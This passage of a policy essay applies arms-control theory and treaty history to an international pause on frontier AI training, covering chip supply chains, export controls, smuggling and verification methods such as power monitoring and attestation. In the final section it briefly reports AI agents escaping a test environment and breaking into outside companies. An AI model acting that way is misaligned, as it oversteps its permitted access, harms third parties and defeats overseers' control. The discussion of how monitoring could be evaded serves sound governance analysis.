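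The model also leaves out states that don't want the weapon. In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman assume that states would benefit from arming if there were no deal, and set aside the other case as uninteresting. That is reasonable for a theory of arms control, but it makes the model of little use for mirror life or most of heritable genome editing.

### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three arms races, beginning with Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But it kept obstructing inspectors, which American officials took as evidence of hidden weapons. The United States invaded in 2003 and found none.

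Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections to protect himself. The United States was secretly helping his opponents, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. Inspectors wanted to enter the palaces where he lived and question the security office that guarded him, which had also been in charge of hiding the weapons. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed involved such places. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime.

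The trade-off between transparency and security is a persuasive explanation of why Iraq resisted inspections. The further claim that there would have been no war without this trade-off is more doubtful. In 1998 the United States made support for removing Saddam its official policy, so he had reason to think that full openness would not end the pressure on him. A state has little reason to comply if it doesn't expect to be rewarded, even if inspections don't threaten its security.

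Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their large warships by treaty but never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in plain view, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military models, and conscription could expand an army quickly, so limits on those forces would have needed inspectors. France insisted on inspections, but Britain refused, partly because its stocks of war material were so low that inspectors would have revealed how little its promise to defend France was worth.

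Coe and Vaynman think inspections could have worked, because the Allies had used them to disarm Germany after 1918 and were satisfied with the results. But the online appendix to *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes Allied inspectors struggling to tell military from civilian machinery in Germany's roughly 7,000 factories. One company made artillery under cover of railway work. If even a defeated country could hide that much, Britain's secrets were not the only obstacle to inspections. Better detection would also not have prevented the collapse of the naval treaties in the 1930s, because Germany and Japan abandoned them openly.

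The Cold War provides closer comparisons, because the rivals stayed the same while the conditions changed. Better satellites made SALT I possible after the freeze proposed in 1964 had failed, and a way to inspect a factory without revealing as much made the INF Treaty possible. As early as 1951, a CIA report noted that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but would expose more American secrets.

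The three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the trade-off important, but Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, so they don't show how often the trade-off prevents agreements. It also depends partly on leaders' judgment, as Soviet leaders showed when they changed their minds about inspections in the 1980s. *Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman 2026) argues more generally that political change at home, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make agreements between rivals possible. Such changes may explain the timing of agreements better than slow improvements in satellites do.

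### Twenty-four weapon technologies

To look beyond selected cases, Vaynman and Volpe listed every type of weapon or weapon platform that states have used since about 1760. The list has 24 technologies, from machine guns to cyber weapons. They rated each one high or low on distinguishability and on integration. They based the distinguishability rating on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, how armed forces deploy it and how quickly somebody could convert a civilian version to military use. They based the integration rating on the technology's range of uses and cost per unit.

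Some technologies changed over time, so the 24 technologies became 29 episodes in four groups.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 episodes: satellites before 1970 and long-range rockets after 1970. Agreements on both. | 16 episodes, including warships, aircraft and artillery. Agreements on most, with no inspections or restricted ones. |
| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. Agreements on 3. | 5 episodes: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology after 1970. One agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention. |

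As the theory predicts, states found it hardest to agree when inspectors would have to look closely and would see much besides the weapon. When military equipment was easy to recognise but widely used, states often avoided inspections altogether, and in eight instances they relied on their own intelligence gathering instead.

Space technology provides the best evidence because it moved from one group to another. Rockets moved in the opposite direction. In 1967 the superpowers agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and American officials were confident that they could recognise an armed Soviet satellite. During the 1970s, satellites gained many more military and civilian uses, and spacecraft became able to meet and dock, which meant that a craft that could repair a satellite could also disable one. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons,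 and failed each time. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that such a ban was impossible to verify, and that inspections would reveal too much.

Poor relations between the United States and the Soviet Union cannot be the whole explanation, because they signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987. But governments also complain about verification when they dislike a treaty for other reasons. The Reagan administration was developing an anti-satellite missile and planning defences in space, so it had much to lose from even a verifiable ban.

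The Biological Weapons Convention is the clearest exception to the pattern. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that the United States accepted a treaty without inspections because it saw little value in the weapons and expected Soviet leaders to feel the same. They count the case as moderate support for their theory because the treaty failed to stop the Soviet programme. That is a fair reading, but the case also shows that the technology did not prevent governments from signing a treaty they could not check.

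A more serious difficulty is that Vaynman and Volpe give chemical and modern biological technology identical ratings. For both, military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and the technology is integrated little in the armed forces but a lot in the economy. Yet they place chemical weapons in the group where agreement is possible and biological weapons in the group where it is almost hopeless. They attribute the difference to the chemical industry's greater willingness to accept inspections. This is plausible, but the two ratings alone would not have predicted the difference.

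The study has other limits common to qualitative work. The researchers made the ratings themselves and generally knew how the talks had ended. Two of the groups contain only two and five episodes, so reclassifying one or two could change the result. The researchers also counted limits that victors imposed on defeated countries, where technology may have mattered very little. But they were careful to exclude components and general technologies, such as electricity, which would have added many hard cases without agreements, mostly because nobody had tried to limit them.

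When civilian and military uses of a technology are hard to tell apart, violations may be harder to detect but easier to end. The political scientist Reid Pauly argues that a government caught misusing dual-use nuclear technology can back down with less embarrassment at home because it can claim that it never broke the rules, according to the Watson Institute's *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2021).

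### Military value and moral taboo

A simpler explanation is that states give up weapons they don't need. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, weigh a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness". They also ask whether an agreement is feasible, which depends on whether the rules are clear, whether states can comply and verify compliance, and how many countries are needed.

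Low military value explains the ban on chemical weapons fairly well, but not perfectly. Scharre and Lamberth point out that even the threat of gas forces an enemy to fight in masks, which restrict breathing and worsen soldiers' aim. If usefulness were all that mattered, more armies would use gas. The explanation is weaker for nuclear weapons, which most states have done without even though they are extremely valuable to a threatened state.

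Military value is better understood as part of the same account than as a competing explanation. In Coe and Vaynman's model, G represents military value, and a less valuable weapon needs less monitoring. This explains why governments could ban blinding lasers without inspectors but wanted an X-ray scanner at a missile factory.

Other scholars emphasise moral revulsion. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), Richard Price argues that people came to regard gas as uncivilised through a series of political choices, beginning before anyone had used it on a large scale. Nina Tannenwald makes a similar case in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam, although neither North Korea nor North Vietnam had any to retaliate with. She finds that American leaders increasingly saw them as unacceptable, not just risky.

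Fear of retaliation explains these cases less easily, though Washington did have to worry about the Soviet Union and China. Some evidence also suggests that the taboo is weak among the public. In experiments published in 2013, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that many Americans would support a nuclear strike on a terrorist laboratory if it was more likely to succeed than conventional bombing.

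A taboo also does more to explain why states don't use a weapon than why they don't own one. Nine states keep nuclear weapons while treating their use as almost unthinkable. Revulsion at chemical weapons did not protect people in Ethiopia or Halabja, who could not retaliate. Perhaps the most important effect of a taboo is to reduce demand in peacetime. Officers don't build careers around a weapon they expect never to use, and a government that wants one has to hide it.

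### Guarantees, sanctions and collusion

Supply and verification also do not explain why so many states that could have built nuclear weapons did not. In Verfassungsblog, Maas reports that states undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Some states saw no need for the weapons. Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, quote a Brazilian navy minister of the early 1980s: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." His remark should not be taken entirely at face value, since his navy was secretly working on uranium enrichment, officially to fuel submarines.

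States that face threats may accept an ally's protection instead of building nuclear weapons, as West Germany, Japan and South Korea did under American nuclear guarantees. But in *Atomic assurance*, Lanoszka (2018) finds that alliances are less effective against proliferation than many people assume, and that they are better at keeping an ally from starting a programme than at stopping one. He thinks an ally's economic or technological dependence on the United States gives Washington its best means of stopping a programme. Supply concentration can therefore matter even when the supplier withholds something other than bomb material.

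Sanctions are hard to judge because their successes are mostly invisible. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* argues that states dependent on the United States learned in the late 1970s that a weapons programme would bring sanctions, and so did not start one. The remaining proliferators were the states with the least to lose from sanctions, which is why sanctions seem to fail when governments impose them.

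Great powers have also worked together to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2015) describe the nonproliferation regime as partly a cartel. The United States and the Soviet Union had seen new nuclear powers disrupt their alliances, so they colluded to coerce states that would not comply. They could manage this only because most states complied voluntarily in return for the benefits of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

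Collusion among the great powers explains enforcement better than detection does. In North Korea and Iran, the great powers had warning but disagreed about what to do. The theory also suggests that the nonproliferation regime will weaken while Washington, Moscow and Beijing are at odds, as the recent votes on Iran indicate. It does little to explain restraint on genome editing or mirror life, where no great power has had to coerce anyone.

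### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty make a difference?

No country has built a bomb while under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its safeguards, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*. But countries with no interest in a bomb gave up the least by joining, so this record may partly reflect which countries joined rather than what the treaty prevented.

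Simply comparing a treaty's members with non-members can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 80 countries have no interest in nuclear weapons and 20 do. All 80 join the treaty, along with 10 of the 20. The treaty has no effect, and half of the interested countries in each group start a weapons programme. Then 5 of the 90 members (about 6%) seek a bomb, compared with 5 of the 10 non-members (50%), so the treaty appears to cut the risk by a factor of nine.

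In a 2016 study, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for differences in how inclined countries are to join treaties. They estimated this inclination from each country's record of joining other treaties, then compared members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty with similarly inclined non-members. Members were still significantly less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Lupu suggest that the treaty reduces uncertainty about what other countries are doing, which gives countries more to lose by cheating, and that it also works through domestic politics.

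CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* disputes that statistics can answer the question. It notes that 13 quantitative studies of the treaty have produced varying results. It calls the treaty's effect a "fundamentally unidentified" question, because membership is too closely tied to the other reasons for not building a bomb. Researchers cannot reliably tell which members never wanted a bomb, which gave up the idea because of the treaty, and which joined intending to cheat.

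This criticism has force because a country may like treaties in general but want a bomb because of one dangerous neighbour, and Fuhrmann and Lupu's method would miss the difference. Almost every country has now joined the treaty, and the few non-members left for comparison are unusual. Fuhrmann and Lupu's result still makes it harder to argue that the treaty merely recorded what its members already intended, but it gives much less reason to be confident about the size of the effect.

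### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a chance to test the same ideas on something other than weapons. It restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. These gases destroy the ozone that protects the earth from ultraviolet radiation. Every country has joined. Rich countries had to stop nearly all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, and total output has fallen by well over 90%.

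Conditions for the Montreal Protocol on CFCs were unusually good. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and one of them, the American firm DuPont, made about a quarter. Those companies could also develop and sell the substitutes, so a ban threatened them less. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and a fund paid for developing countries to switch. Because all these conditions were present together, it is impossible to tell from the treaty's early success which mattered most.

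In 2018, scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the American government's atmospheric agency reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as before. Annual emissions after 2012 were roughly 13,000 tonnes higher than before, although reported production was close to zero. Old foam leaks the gas for decades, so the scientists checked whether leaks could explain the rise, much as nuclear inspectors look for innocent explanations of missing plutonium. They concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again, which would violate the Montreal Protocol.

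Investigators from a campaign group then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap. In 2019, another team used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Chinese authorities inspected foam manufacturers and closed illegal plants. Global emissions fell sharply in 2019.

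By then, supply concentration offered little protection, because small workshops could make the gas and it was still cheaper than the substitutes. Production stopped mainly because it was detected. The wind carried the gas abroad, where it could be measured without access to Chinese factories, so detection exposed no military or commercial secrets. China could also afford to stop, because the gas was worth little to the country as a whole.

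About five years passed between the rise in emissions and the first published warning. That delay was tolerable for a gas that damages the ozone layer over decades, but a state could have built a bomb in that time. The network also had too few stations to locate the rest of the increase.

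## AI chips and training runs under the same two conditions

Like CFCs in 1987, frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, depend on an input that few companies can make, in this case specialised AI chips. Developers create a model by *training* it, which means running huge amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called *weights*. Using the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called *inference*. Both need AI chips, but training a frontier model ties up an enormous number of them at once. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months.

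*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains why the concentrated supply of chips could make AI governable. Governments can detect chips, count them and keep them from particular buyers, and having few suppliers makes all three easier. Chips are easier to control than algorithms, which anyone can copy without a factory.

AI looks much less promising on distinguishability and integration. The same chips can train a dangerous model or run one that answers a company's emails, and both armies and businesses are using AI in many ways. Under Vaynman and Volpe's scheme, AI would fall in the same group as cyber weapons and recent drones, where states have almost never agreed on limits.

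### Who makes the chips

Chip factories print circuits on silicon with light, a process called *lithography*. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light, which glass and air absorb, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with extremely smooth mirrors. One Dutch company, ASML, makes these machines, and one German company, Zeiss, makes the mirrors. The machines would be hard to smuggle, since each one fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*.

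The table covers the supply chain from the mirrors to the data centre. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes the later steps. The shares are rough industry estimates for 2025, and those for memory and design can change quickly.

| Step | Main suppliers | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrors for extreme ultraviolet light | Zeiss (Germany) | One supplier |
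| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | One supplier |
| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (United States) | Three, with TSMC making about nine tenths |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Three, with SK Hynix selling more than half |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon (United States), Huawei (China) | Several, with Nvidia's chips providing more than half of the computing power sold |
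| Renting out computing power | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle (United States), Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent (China) | Three large American firms and many smaller ones |

This supply is very concentrated by the measures used for uranium. The first two steps have one supplier each, and nearly all the other suppliers are in the United States or in places that depend on it for their defence. A replacement would also take a long time to develop. ASML spent about two decades turning extreme ultraviolet lithography into a commercial product, with help from suppliers in several countries.

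China is trying to do it faster. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that produced the light but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Fithian told Nautilus that China can build the second-best kind of lithography machine but still needs foreign components. If those dates are about right, the narrowest chokepoint in the supply chain may restrict China for only a few more years.

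China also has a chokepoint because it refines most of the world's rare earths, which chipmaking equipment needs, so neither government can restrict the other's supply without risking its own. China had also banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but later suspended the ban. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* noted that the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026.

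### Controls, smuggling and licensed sales

In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Dutch government had already kept ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted some less advanced equipment too. Nvidia designed slower chips that fell just under the American limits. The United States tightened the limits in October 2023, and Nvidia designed another chip to fit them.

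American policy then wavered. In 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of that chip, the H20, and within months allowed them again in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of the stronger H200 in return for 25%, according to a CNBC report cited in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). By November 2026 he was suggesting that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, as HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports. Unlike a seller of weapon-grade uranium, Nvidia loses one of the world's largest markets if it has to refuse Chinese customers, so it has lobbied to keep selling to them.

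Smugglers supplied China with some of the chips that the rules barred. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had been smuggled into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. On the day Trump announced the H200 decision, the Justice Department said it had broken up a network that had handled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, including H200s. The width of the estimate's range matters as much as its middle figure. 140,000 chips would be enough for a frontier training run if somebody could bring them all together, and the American government did not know where the smuggled chips were.

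Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad without importing any. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that from 19 November it would require licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, an interview with the former White House official Chris McGuire, had described a still-open gap covering chip factories and an emergency fix in June for a loophole involving overseas subsidiaries. That month the department also applied export controls to a model, restricting foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which went offline.

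China's own output of AI chips remains well behind. Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, and SMIC, a Shanghai company, makes them on older lithography machines. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Fithian says all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI alone. Yet ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models only six or seven months behind American ones. The controls have limited China's hardware much more than the models its companies can build with it.

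### The lessons of CoCom

The United States has coordinated export controls with its allies before. From 1949 until 1994, they restricted sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee in Paris known as CoCom. Members kept common lists of goods without a treaty, and each could sell a listed item only if all the others agreed to an exception. European governments traded more with the East than the United States did, and repeatedly pressed for shorter lists.

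CoCom had no inspectors. Between 1982 and 1984, the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union milling machines for ship propellers, with controllers from the Norwegian firm Kongsberg. American officials said the machines helped make Soviet submarines quieter. They learned of the sale after an employee of a trading company reported it. By then, the machines were already in use.

The political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno have used the history of CoCom to assess the controls on China. Holding the allies together under CoCom took constant bargaining, even though they shared an enemy and relied on American troops. Lind and Mastanduno expect it to be harder now, because China is far more advanced than the Soviet Union was and far more important as a customer. Disagreement within the US government may also make the controls harder to maintain. In the weeks before the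 November rule, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict certain Nvidia chips.

CoCom and the chip controls are both forms of nonproliferation. They can keep a rival behind, but they don't restrain the leading country, where most frontier training takes place.

### How long a small cluster would need

Suppose a frontier training run takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 (a chip announced in 2022) manages in practice. On 100,000 chips the run takes

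5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days.

The same training run would take a hundred times as long on 1,000 chips, about 40 years. The 100,000-chip cluster would draw roughly 140 megawatts, including cooling, and the 1,000-chip cluster about 1.4. The smaller cluster is therefore hard to find, but it is too slow to be useful for this training run, at least at first.

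But researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations. In a 2024 study, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of language model performance had halved about every eight months. Their range was five to fourteen months, or an efficiency gain by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in early 2025 that the factor was about four. The table applies the two ends of the range, and a middle value of three, to the cluster of 1,000 chips.

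| Efficiency gain per year | Time for the run today | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 40 years | About 7 years | About 2 years |
| 3 times | 40 years | About 1.5 years | About 2 months |
| 5.3 times | 40 years | About 3 months | Under 4 days |

These figures are probably too pessimistic about a pause. Researchers made the past gains while they could test ideas on ever larger clusters, which a pause would take away. The run in the table also only reproduces today's frontier. Eichengreen and his colleagues think going significantly beyond it would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Still, a limit that is safe when governments sign it will not stay safe, and nobody knows to within a factor of two or three how quickly it will become unsafe.

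Growth in the number of chips makes this worse. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in which two countries stop advancing but keep building data centres for permitted uses. Each year, a country that broke out would need less time to catch up with the frozen frontier, even though neither side had cheated before then. The agreement holds only as long as the other country would have time to respond. The paper applies this test to Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for a five-year pause in which inspectors count chips and training happens only in audited clusters. The essay *AI breakout time* proposes writing the same idea into the rules. It borrows the Iran deal's approach and defines the limit by how long a skilled team would need to reach a dangerous capability.

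Every method of enforcement also has a size below which it stops working. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals for stopping or limiting AI development, calls this the breakdown point. An inspectorate that could reliably find clusters of 10,000 chips would be enough for a long time in the first row of the table, but for perhaps a year or two in the last row.

### What inspectors could check

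No treaty yet limits AI training, so nobody has tested these measures against a government determined to cheat. But some are much more developed than others.

| Measure | What it would show | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns each chip and where it is | Ordinary record-keeping, but no international register exists |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether the declared chips are there and how they are connected | Familiar from other treaties, untried for AI |
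| Power monitoring | Whether chips declared for inference are training | Demonstrated in research |
| Hardware attestation | What software a chip is running | Sold as a security feature, unproven against a hostile owner |
| Recomputing samples of work | Whether the operator's records are true | Tested in research, not at a frontier data centre |
| Interviews and resident inspectors | What the staff are working on | Long used in arms control, untried between rival AI powers |

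A register would do for chips roughly what IAEA accounting does for uranium, and chips have the advantage that they can be counted individually and don't leave residue in pipes. Fithian thinks governments could find the great majority of existing chips through sales and tax records, since a business that buys $10 million of computers wants to deduct them. That seems right for American companies, but it would work less well for chips that have already been smuggled, or in a country whose government wanted to hide some.

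In *hardware attestation*, a chip uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement about itself and its software. Manufacturers offer this so that customers can trust a rented computer. Attestation for arms control would be harder to secure, because the country under inspection has the chip in its possession and plenty of engineers. Designs for tamper-resistant versions exist, but a convincing test would require experts with time and money to try to break them.

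An inspector recomputes a sample by rerunning some of the operator's recorded work and comparing the results. The sample can be small. If an operator has falsified 300 pieces of work and the inspector reruns a random 1% of all the work, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, assuming a rerun always exposes a false record. Two honest runs can differ slightly, so inspectors need a rule for how much difference to tolerate. They also need a secure place to do the work.

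The most encouraging recent result is a way to detect training from electricity use. Thousands of chips usually work in step during training, so their power use rises and falls with each round of calculation. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that a meter outside the chips can pick up this rhythm even when the operator has declared only inference and tries to disguise the training. In long runs, the method caught most disguised cases within a day, though some conditions weakened it. The meter reveals almost nothing about the model, much as the scanner at Votkinsk revealed little about the permitted missile. The method cannot detect training in buildings without a meter.

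Limits on research are harder to check than limits on training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers having inspectors review training code for new methods and using software to scan people's conversations with AI models for forbidden research. Both checks would cover only monitored chips. Because inference needs relatively few chips, scanning conversations would give high confidence only if nearly all the relevant clusters were monitored. It would also involve searching an enormous number of private conversations.

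AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes a low-tech alternative. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. This could begin without years of chip research, but it would let each government's inspectors read the other country's most valuable trade secrets and would do little to find undeclared laboratories.

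### The draft treaty and the hardwired pause

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that thinks superintelligent AI could well kill everyone, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop dangerous advances until AI development can go ahead safely. People could keep using existing models.

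The draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, one five-hundredth the size of the run in the example. It would set a lower limit of 10²³ for further training of an existing model. Inspectors would monitor runs of 10²² operations or more, which could use only methods on an approved list. Any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100 chips would be supervised as a "covered cluster".

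At the speed assumed above, 16 chips need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a cluster small enough to escape supervision could not easily break the main limit. But if training efficiency tripled every year, after three years the same chips could match the result of such a run in about two months. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, though this restriction is the hardest to verify.

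In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a *hardwired pause*. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make *inference-only chips*, which would run approved models quickly but be impractical for training. Governments would retire the old chips as the new ones arrived. Researchers could still use training-capable chips for declared work in internationally supervised "scientific preserves." The group thinks such a pause could last ten years or more.

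| | MIRI draft treaty | Hardwired pause |
|---|---|---|
| What it stops | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Production of training-capable chips, and frontier training |
| Existing chips | Stay in use under supervision | Stay under supervision until inference-only chips replace them |
| New chips | Go to monitored sites | Can run models but not practically train them |
| Main weakness | Has to police ideas as well as hardware | Depends on chips that manufacturers still have to design and produce in bulk |
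| Length | Until development can proceed safely | About ten years |

The hardwired pause directly addresses the problem of distinguishability. SALT II required some bombers to carry visible features so that satellites could tell them apart, and inference-only chips would do something similar for computing. An inspector who knew that a building held only such chips would not have to check what they were computing. One way to build them is to make a particular model's weights part of the circuit. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), by a group of mostly Chinese state researchers, describes such a design. Few customers today want a chip that becomes obsolete with the next model, but a pause would remove that objection.

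It is uncertain whether inference-only chips would resist conversion to training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates their feasibility as medium and puts them one to four years away. It warns that engineers could probably repurpose some existing inference chips for training without much effort, so manufacturers would have to make the new ones deliberately bad at it. Somebody would then work hard to overcome the restriction. A chip with one model's weights built in seems harder to convert than one that is merely specialised for inference.

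The changeover is the other weak point, because a great many training-capable chips would still exist for the first few years. During that time, the pause would depend on the same registers and monitoring that MIRI's draft needs. Fithian concedes that the verification tools are still in development. In Mint, he and his co-authors also admit that a pause might fail without a thorough census of existing chips, and that companies with approved models could become privileged monopolists.

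Ten years also looks optimistic given the figures above. If efficiency tripled every year for a decade, 1,000 leftover chips could reproduce today's frontier run in about six hours. Even if it improved by 1.8 times a year, they would need about 40 days. The paper says that the length of the pause depends on how fast efficiency improves. A ten-year pause would require either removing nearly all the old chips or sharply slowing research, and slowing research would require restrictions closer to MIRI's.

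### General-purpose chips, secrets and the leader's consent

Chips are useful for nearly everything, so critics argue that limits on them cannot work. The designers of both plans reply that they would leave ordinary computers alone and let inference continue. That reasonably answers the economic worry, as long as large training runs remain the thing to control. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) expects progress to keep requiring such runs but questions whether they are still the key chokepoint. Developers now get part of their gains from later, smaller stages of training and from letting a model compute for longer when it answers.

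*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should preserve the option of restraint. Its proposed regime would consolidate large clusters in monitored data centres but permit inference, because current systems are, in its assessment, not catastrophically dangerous. The paper concedes that if somebody created a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors would also have to monitor inference, down to any small cluster that could run it. Delaying restraint until such a model exists would therefore make verification a much larger job.

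Monitoring also exposes secrets, and in Coe and Vaynman's terms, a deal fails if inspectors learn too much while checking compliance. An AI data centre is hard to open to a rival because armed forces and spy agencies may share it with banks, and because a model's weights are a file, so one theft can give away the whole product. Power meters and attestation are meant to verify specific facts without revealing the rest, which human inspectors inside companies cannot do. Inspections would also expose the leading country more, since the country that is behind has more to learn.

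The United States is ahead and may see no reason to give up its lead, while China may object to a freeze that keeps it in second place, as the Soviet Union did in 1964. Eichengreen and his colleagues answer that the two countries are in a repeated game, where cheating brings an immediate gain but forfeits later cooperation. That argument holds only if both countries expect the game to continue, and a government that thinks the first superintelligence will settle the contest has little reason to value later cooperation.

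ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 or 14 months behind American ones, instead of six or seven, if they could not learn from American developers' released models, published ideas and proven techniques. An American slowdown would therefore slow China as well, and the United States might be able to regulate its own companies without losing its lead. The estimate comes from one analyst and is less applicable to a long pause, which would give China time to become less dependent on American work.

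The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* rejects the nuclear comparison. It says that four more countries have acquired the bomb since the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and credits American power, especially the protection of allies, with keeping the number so low. There is good evidence that American power had this effect, but security guarantees and the treaty worked together, and four additions in over half a century is not an obvious failure. It is harder for advocates of an AI treaty to say what would take the place of a security guarantee. A promise to share access to the best models might work for allies, but hardly for China.

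### Calls to slow down, and the talks with China

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and executives signed a letter asking laboratories to pause training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No major laboratory did. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. They asked for the means to slow down later rather than for an immediate pause.

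Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why companies find it hard to slow down alone. All of them might prefer a slower race, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. But after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into outside companies in July, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

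On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that he denied that an incident had caused the delay and said the company wanted better safeguards first. Smaller research runs continued. He also asked for federal laws requiring risk assessments before each new training run, outside audits and independent assessors working inside companies. Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human intelligence.

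The delay is a real moratorium with a condition for ending it, but it is short and the company polices it itself. Some observers doubt the motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that when Anthropic called for a possible pause in June, Anthropic had reportedly just filed to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion. The timing alone proves little, but Chinese officials who suspect that American companies want to freeze their lead will notice it.

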